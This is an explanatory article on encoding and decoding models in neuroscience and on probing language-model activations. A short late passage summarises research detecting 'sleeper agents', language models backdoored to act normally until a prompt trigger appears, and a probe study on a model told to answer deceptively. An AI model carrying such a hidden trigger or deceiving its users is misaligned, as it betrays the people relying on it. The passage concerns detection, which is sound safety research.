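# Encoding Models and Decoding Models as Tests of How Neural Systems Represent Information

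## What do encoding and decoding models predict?

Encoding and decoding models are statistical models that neuroscientists use to work out what information a brain region's activity carries. An encoding model predicts neural responses from features of what a person or animal is seeing, hearing or doing. A decoding model predicts those features from the responses. Most are regressions, and the same equations apply whether the recordings come from single neurons, from electrodes, or from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity with a delay. Researchers who study artificial neural networks fit the same two kinds of model to the activations of artificial units, and call the decoding model a probe.

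### One table, two regressions

The data for both models fit in one table, which Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) call U in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*. Each column is an activity profile, the responses of one response channel to all stimuli. A response channel is one measured unit of activity, such as a neuron, an electrode, an artificial unit or a voxel (the small block of tissue that is the unit of an fMRI image). Each row is an activity pattern, the responses of all channels to one stimulus or, more generally, one experimental condition.

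Here is an invented example with four images, three channels and no noise. Two numbers describe each image: the strengths of its vertical and horizontal stripes.

| Image | Vertical | Horizontal | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The two stripe columns make up a feature space, a set of variables that the responses depend on under some hypothesis, with a value for each stimulus. An encoding model predicts one channel at a time as a weighted sum of the features. For channel 2 the weights are 1 and 1, since its response is always the sum of the two stripe strengths. For channel 1 they are 2 and 0. A decoding model predicts one feature at a time as a weighted sum of the channels. Half of channel 1 equals the vertical strength, and so does channel 2 minus a third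 of channel 3. In real, noisy recordings, those two formulas would not be equally accurate, and the fitted model would use the mix of channels that gave the smallest error.

As regressions, the two models look like this:

Encoding: *u* = *Fw* + *e*

Decoding: *f* = *Ux* + *e*

In the encoding equation, *u* is the activity profile of one channel, *F* is the table of features and *w* holds one weight per feature. In the decoding equation, *f* is the column of values for one feature, *U* is the table of responses and *x* holds one weight per channel. The term *e* is the error in predicting responses in the encoding model and the stimulus in the decoding model. Holdgraf, Rieger and colleagues (2017), in *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology*, write both models this way for recordings in which every row is a moment in time. The encoding model then uses features from the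 recent past to predict current activity, while the decoding model uses current activity to predict what the stimulus was a moment ago.

The invented table also shows the difference between a code's content and its representational format. Format is how the responses arrange the information: which variables they express, how strongly, and what kind of readout recovers them. A weighted sum of the channels recovers the strength of either kind of stripe. The channels also show whether an image has exactly one kind of stripe (A and B do, while C, D and a blank screen do not), but no cut-off on a weighted sum separates these two groups. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen reserve the word "explicit" for content that biological neurons could decode in a single step, and a weighted sum is the usual example of such a step.

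Neither an encoding nor a decoding regression can show that a region "represents" a feature, although papers often describe a successful model that way. By Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen's definition, activity is a representation only if it serves to convey some content within the brain's overall function, which implies that downstream neurons use it in a way that contributes to behaviour. Data on stimuli and neural responses alone can't show whether they do. To test this, experimenters have to change the activity itself and see whether behaviour changes with it.

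### From pixels to features

The invented table supplied the features, but a photograph comes as a grid of pixel brightnesses, and responses in visual cortex are not weighted sums of pixels. *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (Naselaris, Kay and colleagues, 2011) describes the usual solution, which uses three abstract spaces. The input space has one axis per pixel, so each image is a point in it. The feature space has one axis per feature, and the activity space has one axis per voxel. The step from pixels to features is nonlinear, and the researcher fixes it in advance and uses the same one for every voxel. The step from features to voxels is linear, and only its weights have to come from the brain data. The paper calls such a feature space linearizing because, if the hypothesis is right, each voxel's response is a weighted sum of the features.

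Their main illustration is an earlier experiment, *Identifying natural images from human brain activity* (Kay, Naselaris and colleagues, 2008). It concerned V1, V2 and V3, early stages of visual processing in the cortex, and used Gabor wavelets as features. A Gabor wavelet is a small patch of stripes that fades out at the edges, with a particular position, size, orientation and stripe width. In the fixed step, the researchers multiplied the image by a wavelet, pixel by pixel, and added up the products to measure how well the two matched. They did the same with a second wavelet, identical except that its stripes were shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Then they squared both sums, added them and took the square root. The result, called contrast energy, stays the same if light and dark stripes are swapped, whereas each of the original sums would change sign.

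When Kay and colleagues skipped this arithmetic and fed the raw matches into the linear step, the fits were very poor. The final model had wavelets at five stripe widths, on grids ranging from a single position to 16 by 16, with eight orientations at each position. This gave 2,728 contrast energies. With a term for overall brightness and a constant, each voxel had 2,730 fitted numbers.

The same scheme works with features other than stripes. Naselaris and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Mitchell and others in which people looked at labelled pictures of everyday objects, and the features measured how each object's name co-occurs with 25 common verbs. The scheme also fits decoding, with the linear step reversed. In a 2003 experiment by Cox and Savoy, the features were category labels, such as birds, chairs, garden gnomes, horses and teapots, and a linear classifier mapped voxel activity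 onto them. The step from a photograph's pixels to the label "teapot" is highly nonlinear, but the experimenters didn't have to fit it because they knew what they had shown.

### Identifying a photograph from brain activity

The 2008 experiment had two participants, who were both also authors on the paper. Over five scanning sessions, each participant viewed 1,750 greyscale photographs twice, for a second at a time, and another 120 photographs 13 times. The photographs showed animals, buildings, food, people, indoor and outdoor scenes, and textures. The team reduced each voxel's time course to one number per photograph, which yields a table like the invented one above but with roughly 5,000 columns.

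They fitted the encoding weights on the 1,750 photographs, then used the other 120 to test whether they could identify which photograph a person was looking at from the measured activity pattern. The models predicted the pattern each of the 120 candidates would evoke, and the algorithm picked the candidate whose predicted pattern correlated best with the measured one. It was right for 110 of 120 photographs (92%) in one participant and 86 of 120 (72%) in the other, while guessing would be right 0.8% of the time. Those rates were for patterns averaged over the 13 viewings, and they fell to 51% and 32% with single viewings. Enlarging the set of candidates to 1,000 photographs lowered the first participant's rate only from 92% to 82%.

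Identification is a decoding task, since it goes from activity to image, but Kay and colleagues trained no decoder for it. They used the encoding models to predict the activity each candidate photograph would evoke, then compared these predictions with the measured activity. The method can therefore identify photographs for which no response was previously recorded. A classifier that learns one label per photograph can't do this, because it has no label for a new one. The team also built a workaround, which found the training photograph with the most similar activity and then chose the candidate that looked most like it. It identified at most 7 of the 120 photographs correctly.

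Early visual areas are laid out as maps of the visual field, so a model can identify some photographs using only the location of contrast in the picture. A model of this kind identified 55% of the photographs on average across the two participants, compared with 82% for the wavelet model. The wavelet model's advantage came more from stripe width than from orientation. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, which revisits these results, points out that orientation helped only when the model lacked a separate stripe-width preference for each voxel.

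### Testing on held-out data

The 120 test photographs were not used to fit the weights. With 2,730 weights and 1,750 training photographs, some setting of the weights could reproduce a voxel's training responses almost perfectly, including the noise, but fail to predict any other responses. This is overfitting, and the standard protection is to score a model on held-out data, which had no influence on the fit. The held-out data must not influence any other modelling choice either, such as which voxels to use. Kay and colleagues used only the 500 voxels that their models predicted best, and they left out the photograph they were about to identify when ranking the voxels. In recordings over time, neighbouring moments resemble each other, so a random split puts near-copies of the test data into the training set. Holdgraf and colleagues therefore advise keeping stretches such as whole sentences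 together.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) argue in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that how a result should be interpreted depends on how new the held-out data are. The easiest test uses new measurements of the same stimuli. That is enough when the stimuli cover the whole domain, as the five fingers do in a study of how motor cortex represents fingers. In vision they never do, so the model has to be tested on new stimuli. The 120 photographs were new stimuli, but they were drawn at random from the same collections as the training set. A harder test would use images from a different population, such as line drawings for a model trained on photographs.

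How far a claim generalizes depends on what was tested. Kay and colleagues tested their models on photographs that were not used in training, so the result supports a claim about natural photographs in general, but only for two people. Retesting the training photographs would have supported a claim about those photographs only. The models for the first participant also worked in later sessions, identifying 82% of 120 further photographs about two months later and all 12 photographs in another set after more than a year.

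Holding data out exposes overfitting, and ridge regression reduces it. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared error ‖*u* − *Fw*‖². Ridge regression penalises large weights by minimising ‖*u* − *Fw*‖² + λ‖*w*‖², and the solution is *w* = (*F*ᵀ*F* + λ*I*)⁻¹*F*ᵀ*u*, where *I* is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, and as λ grows the weights shrink towards zero. To choose λ, researchers split the training data again, fit with a range of values on one part, and keep the value that best predicts the other part, leaving the test set unused until the end. The penalty is equivalent to assuming beforehand that the weights follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and we will see later that this assumption is part of the hypothesis under test. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) teach ridge regression for fMRI in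 *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*. Kay and colleagues used a related method called early stopping, in which they started all weights at zero, improved them in small steps, and quit once the error on a reserved fifth of the training responses no longer fell. Gabor wavelets still perform well. *A 2D Gabor-wavelet baseline model out-performs a 3D surface model* used wavelet features with ridge regression as the baseline, which outperformed the 3D model in cortex that responds to scenes.

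### Explained variance and the noise ceiling

The usual score for an encoding model is explained variance, R². It compares the model's squared error with the squared error of someone who guesses the channel's mean response every time:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of the mean)

Suppose a channel responds 2, 0, 2 and 4 to four held-out images, and a model predicts 1, 1, 2 and 4. Predicting the mean response, 2, for every image gives a total squared error of 8. The model's error is 2, so its R² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A second model that predicted 2, 4, 2 and 0 would have an error of 32 and an R² of −3. R² can be negative on held-out data because the fitted weights are not guaranteed to predict the responses better than their mean does. Many papers instead report the correlation between predicted and actual responses. The sign of the correlation matters, because the second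 model's correlation is −1, which becomes a perfect score of 1 when squared.

Even the true model would not reach an R² of 1, because the same image evokes a somewhat different response each time. The best score that any model could reach, given that unreliability, is the noise ceiling. Researchers estimate it from repeated presentations. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* gives a common recipe: take the variance of a voxel's response across repeats of the same image, average it over images, and call that the noise variance. Subtract it from the total variance, and what remains is the signal variance, the part that comes from real differences between images. For responses averaged over *n* repeats, *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* then computes

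noise ceiling = *s*² / (*s*² + 1/*n*)

where *s*² is the signal variance divided by the noise variance. If signal makes up a quarter of the variance in a voxel, *s*² is 1/3. The ceiling is then 25% for single presentations, 50% for averages of three and 81% for averages of thirteen. A model with an R² of 0.4 sounds mediocre, but on averages of three repeats from this voxel it would have captured four fifths of what there was to predict.

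Holdgraf and colleagues describe another method, which randomly splits the responses to repeats of each stimulus into two halves, averages each half, scores one average against the other, and does this many times. Because both averages contain noise, the score tends to be lower than a noise-free prediction could achieve.

Kay and colleagues estimated a ceiling for the identification rate. They replaced the models' predictions with averages of real responses to each photograph, resampled from single viewings, so that only variability in the measurements could cause a mistake. The estimates suggested that the second participant's rate was lower than the first's (72% versus 92%) because the recordings were noisier, not because the models were worse. Consistent with this, 32% of the first participant's V1 voxels passed the team's threshold for signal relative to noise, compared with 18% of the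 second participant's.

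## What does successful decoding show about a neural code?

If a decoder performs better than chance on held-out data, the responses contain information about the stimulus. Suppose an experimenter shows one picture of a cat and one of a dog many times each, and a decoder correctly identifies the picture from 80% of new measurements. The responses to the two pictures must differ, because otherwise no decoder could do better than guessing.

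Information theory puts a number on this. The mutual information between a stimulus property *T* and the responses *R* is

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the responses are known. With two equally likely pictures, *H*(*T*) is 1 bit. A decoder that is right 80% of the time for each picture leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the responses carry at least 0.28 bits. They may carry more, since a better decoder might make fewer mistakes.

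An encoding model could also show that the responses carry information. Kriegeskorte and Douglas attribute the popularity of decoders for this purpose to how they handle noise. Neighbouring channels often share noise, and a decoder can account for this because it uses all channels together. Wrong assumptions about the noise lower the decoder's held-out accuracy, so they usually lead to a missed effect rather than a false discovery.

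Failing to decode a variable is much weaker evidence about a neural code than decoding it successfully. The recordings may be too noisy, the training set too small, or the information in a form that the decoder can't use.

### Object category in the retina

Everything people can tell about an object by looking at it passes through the retina. Retinal responses to a photograph therefore contain information about whether it shows a cat or a dog, and a sufficiently powerful decoder with enough training data could extract it, much as image-recognition networks do from pixels. Processing a signal can't add information about its source, a mathematical result called the data-processing inequality, so later visual areas can't contain more information about the animal than the retina passed to them. If the decoder is unrestricted, successful decoding of object category therefore doesn't distinguish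 a region that recognises animals from the retina.

The format of the information changes between the retina and later areas. Kriegeskorte and Douglas expect the retinal patterns for cats and dogs to be so intermixed that no cut-off on a weighted sum would separate them. If a linear decoder can separate them in another region, the difference is explicit there, in the sense of the previous section. A linear decoder therefore tests the format of information as well as its presence. The common claim that decoding tests only presence is true of unrestricted decoders.

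A slightly more powerful decoder can succeed where a weaker one fails on the same responses. In the invented table of striped images, a linear decoder couldn't pick out the images with exactly one kind of stripe. If the decoder can also multiply channel 1 by channel 3 and subtract the product from channel 2, it gets 1 for images A and B, −4 for C, −9 for D and 0 for a blank screen, so a cut-off at 0.5 separates A and B from the rest.

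Decoding accuracy well below 100% only partly shows the format in which a region represents information. If a linear decoder correctly classifies images as cats or dogs 70% of the time, the region has some linearly decodable information about the difference. The errors could come from noise and the many unrecorded neurons, or the region's activity patterns for cats and dogs may themselves overlap.

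### New measurements or new animals

Even a linear decoder reveals little about format if it is tested on the same pictures it was trained on. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a linear decoder should be able to distinguish one cat picture from one dog picture using activity in the retina, V1 or high-level visual areas, because two different pictures evoke different patterns in all of them.

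A linear decoder has a weight for every channel, and when there are more channels than pictures, it can generally split the pictures into any two groups. With 500 channels and 40 photographs, it could learn to separate cats from dogs, but it could also learn to separate weekday photographs from weekend ones. Either decoder could then do well on new measurements of the same 40 photographs.

Experimenters can fix this by training the decoder on some cats and dogs and testing it on others. The weekday decoder would then fail, and a cat-and-dog decoder trained on the retina presumably would too. Success in a higher area would mean that its responses to cats as a group differ from its responses to dogs as a group in a way that a weighted sum can detect. It still wouldn't show which visual features produce the difference, such as the shape of the ears or eyes. To find out, experimenters could make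 artificial images that contain only some of these features and test the same decoder on them. They can also train a decoder on seen objects and test it on imagined ones, or test it at a different time after the stimulus, as a later section describes.

The same problem arises when researchers pool experiments. *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* (Varoquaux and Thirion, 2014) discusses a study by Poldrack and colleagues that combined eight fMRI studies covering 22 cognitive concepts. Its decoder could predict which concepts were involved from the brain images of people who were not in the training data. But the training and test sets contained the same experimental protocols, so the decoder may have been identifying the protocols rather than the concepts.

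### Why decoder weights mislead

Once a decoder works, it is tempting to look for the channels with the largest weights and conclude that the information is there. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show with only two channels why this can go wrong. Channel 1 records a signal of interest *s* plus a disturbance *d*, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 records only the disturbance:

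*x*₁ = *s* + *d*

*x*₂ = *d*

The best decoder recovers *s* exactly by subtracting channel 2 from channel 1, which gives the channels weights of 1 and −1. The weights are equal in magnitude even though channel 2 contains no signal, and the minus sign doesn't mean that channel 2's activity goes down when the signal goes up.

Ignoring negative weights wouldn't help. In another example from the same paper, the mean of channel 1 is 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while the mean of channel 2 is zero in both. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding them cancels some of it, and the best linear decoder gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Channel 2 alone is useless for telling the conditions apart, with a correlation of 0.04 with the condition, but including it raises the decoder's correlation with the condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

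The correction is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, Σₓ, which holds each channel's variance and its covariance with every other channel. For a decoder of one variable, this gives

*a* = Σₓ*w* / *v*

where *w* holds the weights, *v* is the variance of the decoder's output, and *a* shows how strongly each channel reflects that output. (For several variables at once, the formula is *A* = Σₓ*W*Σ_ŝ⁻¹, where Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the outputs.) In the heartbeat example, suppose that *s* has a variance of 1, *d* has a variance of 4, and the two are uncorrelated. Channel 1 then has a variance of 5, channel 2 has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. The output is *s*, so *v* is 1:

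*a*₁ = 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1

*a*₂ = 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

The zero correctly shows that channel 2 has no signal. The correction works because Σₓ*w* is the covariance of each channel with the decoder's output. In effect, it turns the decoder into an encoding model whose only feature is the decoder's output. For a decoder fitted by ordinary least squares, the corrected map has the same shape as a map of each channel's covariance with the true labels, which can be computed without a decoder. The decoder's advantage is its accuracy, which doesn't make the corrected map any better at locating the signal.

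Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated 64-channel datasets in which they knew where the signal was. The raw weights of an unregularised classifier correlated with the true map at 0.44. Penalising large weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty, while the corrected maps reached 0.96 to 0.99. The raw weights also showed a patch of apparent activity in a corner with no signal. The patch appeared consistently across datasets, so a significance test on the weights would have found it significant.

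Small weights can also mislead. When two voxels carry the same information, a penalty that favours few nonzero weights may keep one voxel and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. Varoquaux and Thirion note that many different weight maps can predict about equally well.

Even after the correction, if the decoder's output still contains noise, the map will show channels that record only that noise. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial that applies the correction to magnetic recordings of brain activity, therefore advises caution with the maps of decoders that perform poorly. A corrected map can also highlight channels that follow another brain process, if it tends to occur with the one under study. Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest a simpler policy of interpreting only the decoder's accuracy. Researchers can still locate information by fitting a separate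 decoder to each brain region, or to a small window that they move through the brain.

Whether a decoder's raw weights are enough depends on its purpose. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where a signal comes from, but a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient only needs to decode the signal accurately, so raw weights will do.

### Probes and control tasks

Researchers who probe language models have also debated how powerful a decoder should be. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that labels words by part of speech finds grammar in a network's activations or learns the labelling task itself. They studied ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence.

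Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label from the real task's 45 tags, and the word keeps that label wherever it occurs. Since the labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the gap in accuracy between the real task and the control task "selectivity".

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
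|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorising words. Selectivity also complicated a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4), possibly because the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

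Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, replied that researchers who want to measure information should use the most accurate probe they can find. Any probe gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They also objected that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

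They then made essentially the retina argument. BERT, another language model, almost certainly never gives two different sentences exactly the same vectors, so one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. By the data-processing inequality, the vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would teach us only about language, not about BERT.

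Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show how far real probes are from perfect ones. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about parts of speech, but in six of eleven languages the estimates were lower for BERT because the probes had limited data to learn from. The researchers concluded that the field needed a proper definition of how *easy* information is to extract.

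I think both sides were right about different questions. The strongest probe best measures how much information a representation contains, but learning about the format of that information requires a restricted probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a score that accounts for both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it.

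### Probing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the original version, which assigns each word a random part of speech. Others adapt the control to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched in elsewhere. Early activations worked more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it. *Excess Separability* (2026), which probes for signs that a model has seen benchmark questions in training, requires a further control, the best classifier that can be built from surface differences between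 the two sets of questions.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend using control tasks, choosing the simplest adequate probe, and checking results across random seeds and data splits. They treat a successful probe as a source of hypotheses about what information a network uses, which researchers must then test by changing the activations. In one such test, amnesic probing, researchers remove the direction that a probe reads and check whether the network's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the network may still be using another copy of the information stored elsewhere.

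Recent results show why the extra step matters. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe was 100% accurate at all 32 layers of the model Chameleon-7B, but interventions had by far their clearest effect at layer 5. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), probe weights and differences between average activations pointed in different directions, but they classified a medical model's failures into three types about equally well (51.2% and 51.5%, compared with about a third for guessing).

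Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a problem with probe weights that resembles the one in brain imaging. They studied a truthfulness probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing the 16 features that best matched the probe's weights changed 6.1% of the answers. Removing 16 features selected for both their match to the weights and their activity changed 17.6%.

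Some uses of probes need no causal claim. To raise an alarm, for example, a probe only needs to read information that is present in the model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and others on detecting "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector was a single direction in the model's activations, computed from pairs of prompts such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. It scored above 99% at separating triggered from normal inputs, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

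## Why can predicting responses test a format that decoding leaves open?

A decoder's score measures only how well it recovers the variable that the experimenter chose. Once it recovers that variable perfectly, its score can't rise, whatever else the responses contain. An encoding model's score measures how well it predicts the responses, so the score is less than perfect if they vary in any way that the model's features don't predict. In their 2011 review, Naselaris and colleagues used this difference to argue that an encoding model can in principle describe a brain region completely, while a decoding model can't.

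### The completeness argument

By a complete description they meant a list of all the features that the region represents. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Only part of the variance in a region's responses depends on the stimulus or task. The rest is noise, which no model can predict.
2. A model with the right features and enough training data would predict all of the variance that isn't noise, so its score would reach the noise ceiling.
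3. Once a model has reached the ceiling, no other features can improve its predictions.
4. Therefore, the features of that model are a complete list of what the region represents.

Decoding has no such stopping point. Even if a decoder recovers an object's category perfectly, the same responses might also allow perfect decoding of its size, its colour, or something nobody has thought of. The decoder's score doesn't show how many such variables remain. Naselaris and colleagues saw no upper limit on the number of feature spaces that one might decode from a region, so no number of successful decoders could complete the list.

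The premises don't quite support the conclusion. Different sets of features can make identical predictions, as the next section explains, so reaching the ceiling doesn't single out one set. It does show that the model predicts everything in the measured responses that depends on the stimulus.

### Two codes with the same decoding accuracy

In an invented example, an experimenter shows coloured shapes, each described by two variables. Variable *a* is 1 for red and −1 for green, and *b* is 1 for a circle and −1 for a square. All four combinations are equally common. One brain region uses code 1, which has two channels with responses *a* and *b*. Another uses code 2, which adds a third channel with response 2*ab*.

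| Stimulus | *a* | *b* | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Red square | 1 | −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1, −2 |
| Green circle | −1 | 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1, −2 |
| Green square | −1 | −1 | −1, −1 | −1, −1, 2 |

Colour and shape can both be decoded perfectly from either code, because one of the first two channels gives colour and the other gives shape. The codes also contain the same information, since either is enough to tell which of the four stimuli appeared, but they differ in format. A downstream neuron could fire only for red circles and green squares by applying a cut-off to the third channel of code 2, whereas no cut-off on a weighted sum of code 1's channels would produce that response.

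Suppose we fit a linear encoding model to each code, with *a* and *b* as its features. The channels that respond with *a* and *b* each have a variance of 1, so code 1 has a total variance of 2, and the model explains all of it. In code 2, the third channel has a variance of 4, which brings the total to 6. That channel's average response is zero for red shapes, green shapes, circles and squares, so the best weights for it are both zero. The model therefore explains 2 of the 6, or one third.

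The contrast survives noise. If every channel has independent noise with a variance of 1, the best linear decoders and the encoding model score as follows:

| | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy for colour | 84% | 84% |
| Decoding accuracy for shape | 84% | 84% |
| Variance explained by *a* and *b* | 50% | 22% |
| Noise ceiling | 50% | 67% |

The encoding model reaches the ceiling in code 1 but falls far below it in code 2, and an experimenter can see that gap without knowing what the third channel does.

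A decoder for *ab* would also distinguish the codes, but a researcher would have to think of trying one. Without noise, the decoder would recover *ab* perfectly from code 2, while no weighted sum of code 1's channels correlates with *ab*.

Decoding can be exhaustive for a fixed set of stimuli. With four stimuli, any variable that takes one value per stimulus is a weighted sum of *a*, *b*, *ab* and a constant, so an experimenter could use three decoders to determine everything that is linearly decodable. Kriegeskorte and Douglas make a related point that the distances between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli, properly corrected for noise, fully characterise the linearly decodable information. In practice, decoding is usually not exhaustive because people test only a few variables that interest them.

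Decoding can also detect a variable that encoding misses. Suppose the third channel responded with 0.1*ab* instead of 2*ab*. Then *a* and *b* would explain 99.5% of the variance, and most researchers would call the model complete. If the noise were low enough, a decoder for *ab* would still be nearly perfect. The variance a variable explains depends on how strongly the channels express it, but even a weak signal may affect the neurons that receive it.

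The example also depends on the fitted step being linear. If the encoding model could multiply its features together, *a* and *b* would explain all of code 2 as well, and the scores would no longer show the difference in format. An unrestricted encoding model therefore tests format no better than the unrestricted decoders of the previous section.

### Scoring rival hypotheses on one scale

Naselaris and colleagues also claim that rival encoding models are easier to compare than rival decoders. Suppose one researcher thinks that a region represents stripes, and another thinks that it represents the kind of scene in a picture. A decoder for the kind of scene is scored by the percentage of answers it gets right. A decoder for wavelet energies, which vary continuously, is scored by something like a correlation. It is hard to say whether 70% correct is better than a correlation of 0.5. Encoding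 models based on the two hypotheses both predict the response of each voxel, so their scores are directly comparable.

Naselaris, Prenger and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian reconstruction of natural images from human brain activity*, made this comparison using the responses to photographs that Kay and colleagues had recorded. They fitted two models to every voxel, one using Gabor wavelets and the other using only a label for each scene's category. The two models predicted activity about equally well, but in different voxels. The wavelet model did best in early visual areas, while the category model did best in later visual areas, further forward in the brain, where category alone explained much of the variance in the responses. In some voxels, both models predicted activity poorly.

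Decoders could easily have obscured this division. Photographs of buildings tend to have more straight edges than photographs of animals, so a decoder might identify the category from early visual areas too. The same correlation can improve the predictions of an encoding model with the wrong features, as a later section discusses, but the encoding comparison includes a wavelet model that could explain the same variance.

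Measuring information in bits would put decoders of categories and decoders of continuous variables on a common scale, but it would not distinguish the two codes above. Without noise, both carry one bit about colour and one bit about shape.

The comparison also needs suitable stimuli. Many fMRI experiments use two or more discrete conditions, such as faces and houses, chosen to test a single hypothesis. If the analysis treats all faces alike and all houses alike, models based on almost any difference between faces and houses will make the same predictions. Naselaris and colleagues therefore recommend a random selection of natural scenes, which differ in edges, categories and many features in between. However, the resulting data are harder to analyse.

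A shared scale is useful only if researchers compare several models on it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that the success of a single model, whether encoding or decoding, does little to constrain theory. In *A 2D Gabor-wavelet baseline model out-performs a 3D surface model*, for example, the 3D model's predictions could have looked like evidence that scene-responsive cortex represents surfaces if the researchers hadn't included the wavelet baseline. Dupré la Tour and colleagues treat the best-predicting feature space as the best single hypothesis about a voxel, but they also fit joint models because many voxels represent several feature spaces at once.

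### The limits of a complete description

A model that reaches the noise ceiling is complete only for the kind of stimuli tested. Suppose an experimenter studies code 2 but shows only circles. Then *b* is always 1, and the third channel's response is 2*a*. A model based on colour alone explains all the variance and looks complete, but it will mispredict the third channel's response when a square appears. Natural photographs make this less likely, but some features nearly always occur together in them too.

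The description also covers only the channels that were measured. Someone who recorded just the first two channels of code 2 would conclude that *a* and *b* were enough. This is a serious concern for fMRI because a voxel pools the activity of many neurons. If half the neurons in a voxel responded with 2*ab* and the other half with −2*ab*, their responses would cancel out.

Discover Magazine's *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?* describes an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which something like this may have happened. They showed macaques the faces of five men, each from five angles. A decoder of the fMRI patterns could tell with high accuracy which way a face was pointing, but not whose face it was. Electrodes aimed at face-selective cortex in the temporal lobe did pick up identity. An encoding model that used only viewpoint might have reached the noise ceiling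 for the voxels while describing the neurons inside them poorly.

The definition of noise adds a further restriction. Naselaris and colleagues define it as any activity that isn't reliably associated with the stimulus or task. This includes noise from the scanner and from breathing, but it can also include effects of arousal, attention and memory when the experiment doesn't control them. Suppose that a channel's response is *a* + *m*, where *m* is 1 or −1 depending on what the person is remembering. Because *m* changes unpredictably between repeats of the same image, it lowers the noise ceiling for single presentations to 50%. A model whose only feature is *a* reaches that ceiling but misses the other half of the variance, which reflects something the brain represents. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* also mentions adaptation, a change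 in the response after earlier stimulation, as a source of variance that models may leave out.

The completeness argument assumes that a model reaches the ceiling, and it establishes much less when the model falls short. The encoding models in *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* (2025), for example, did not capture all the signal variance in the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI responses to photographs. The shortfall might come from a missing feature or from too little training data, which leaves the weights inaccurate even when the features are right.

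### Deriving a decoder from an encoding model

An encoding model that includes a description of the noise can also be turned around. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the features *f* once the responses *r* are known:

*p*(*f* | *r*) ∝ *p*(*r* | *f*) × *p*(*f*)

The term *p*(*r* | *f*) comes from the encoding model. The prior, *p*(*f*), is how common the features are among the stimuli, and it does not depend on the brain. If the first channel of either code above has a noise variance of 1 and its response is 0.5, that response is about 2.7 times as likely for a red shape as for a green one. The probability that the shape is red is then 73% if the two colours are equally common, and 96% if 90% of the shapes are red.

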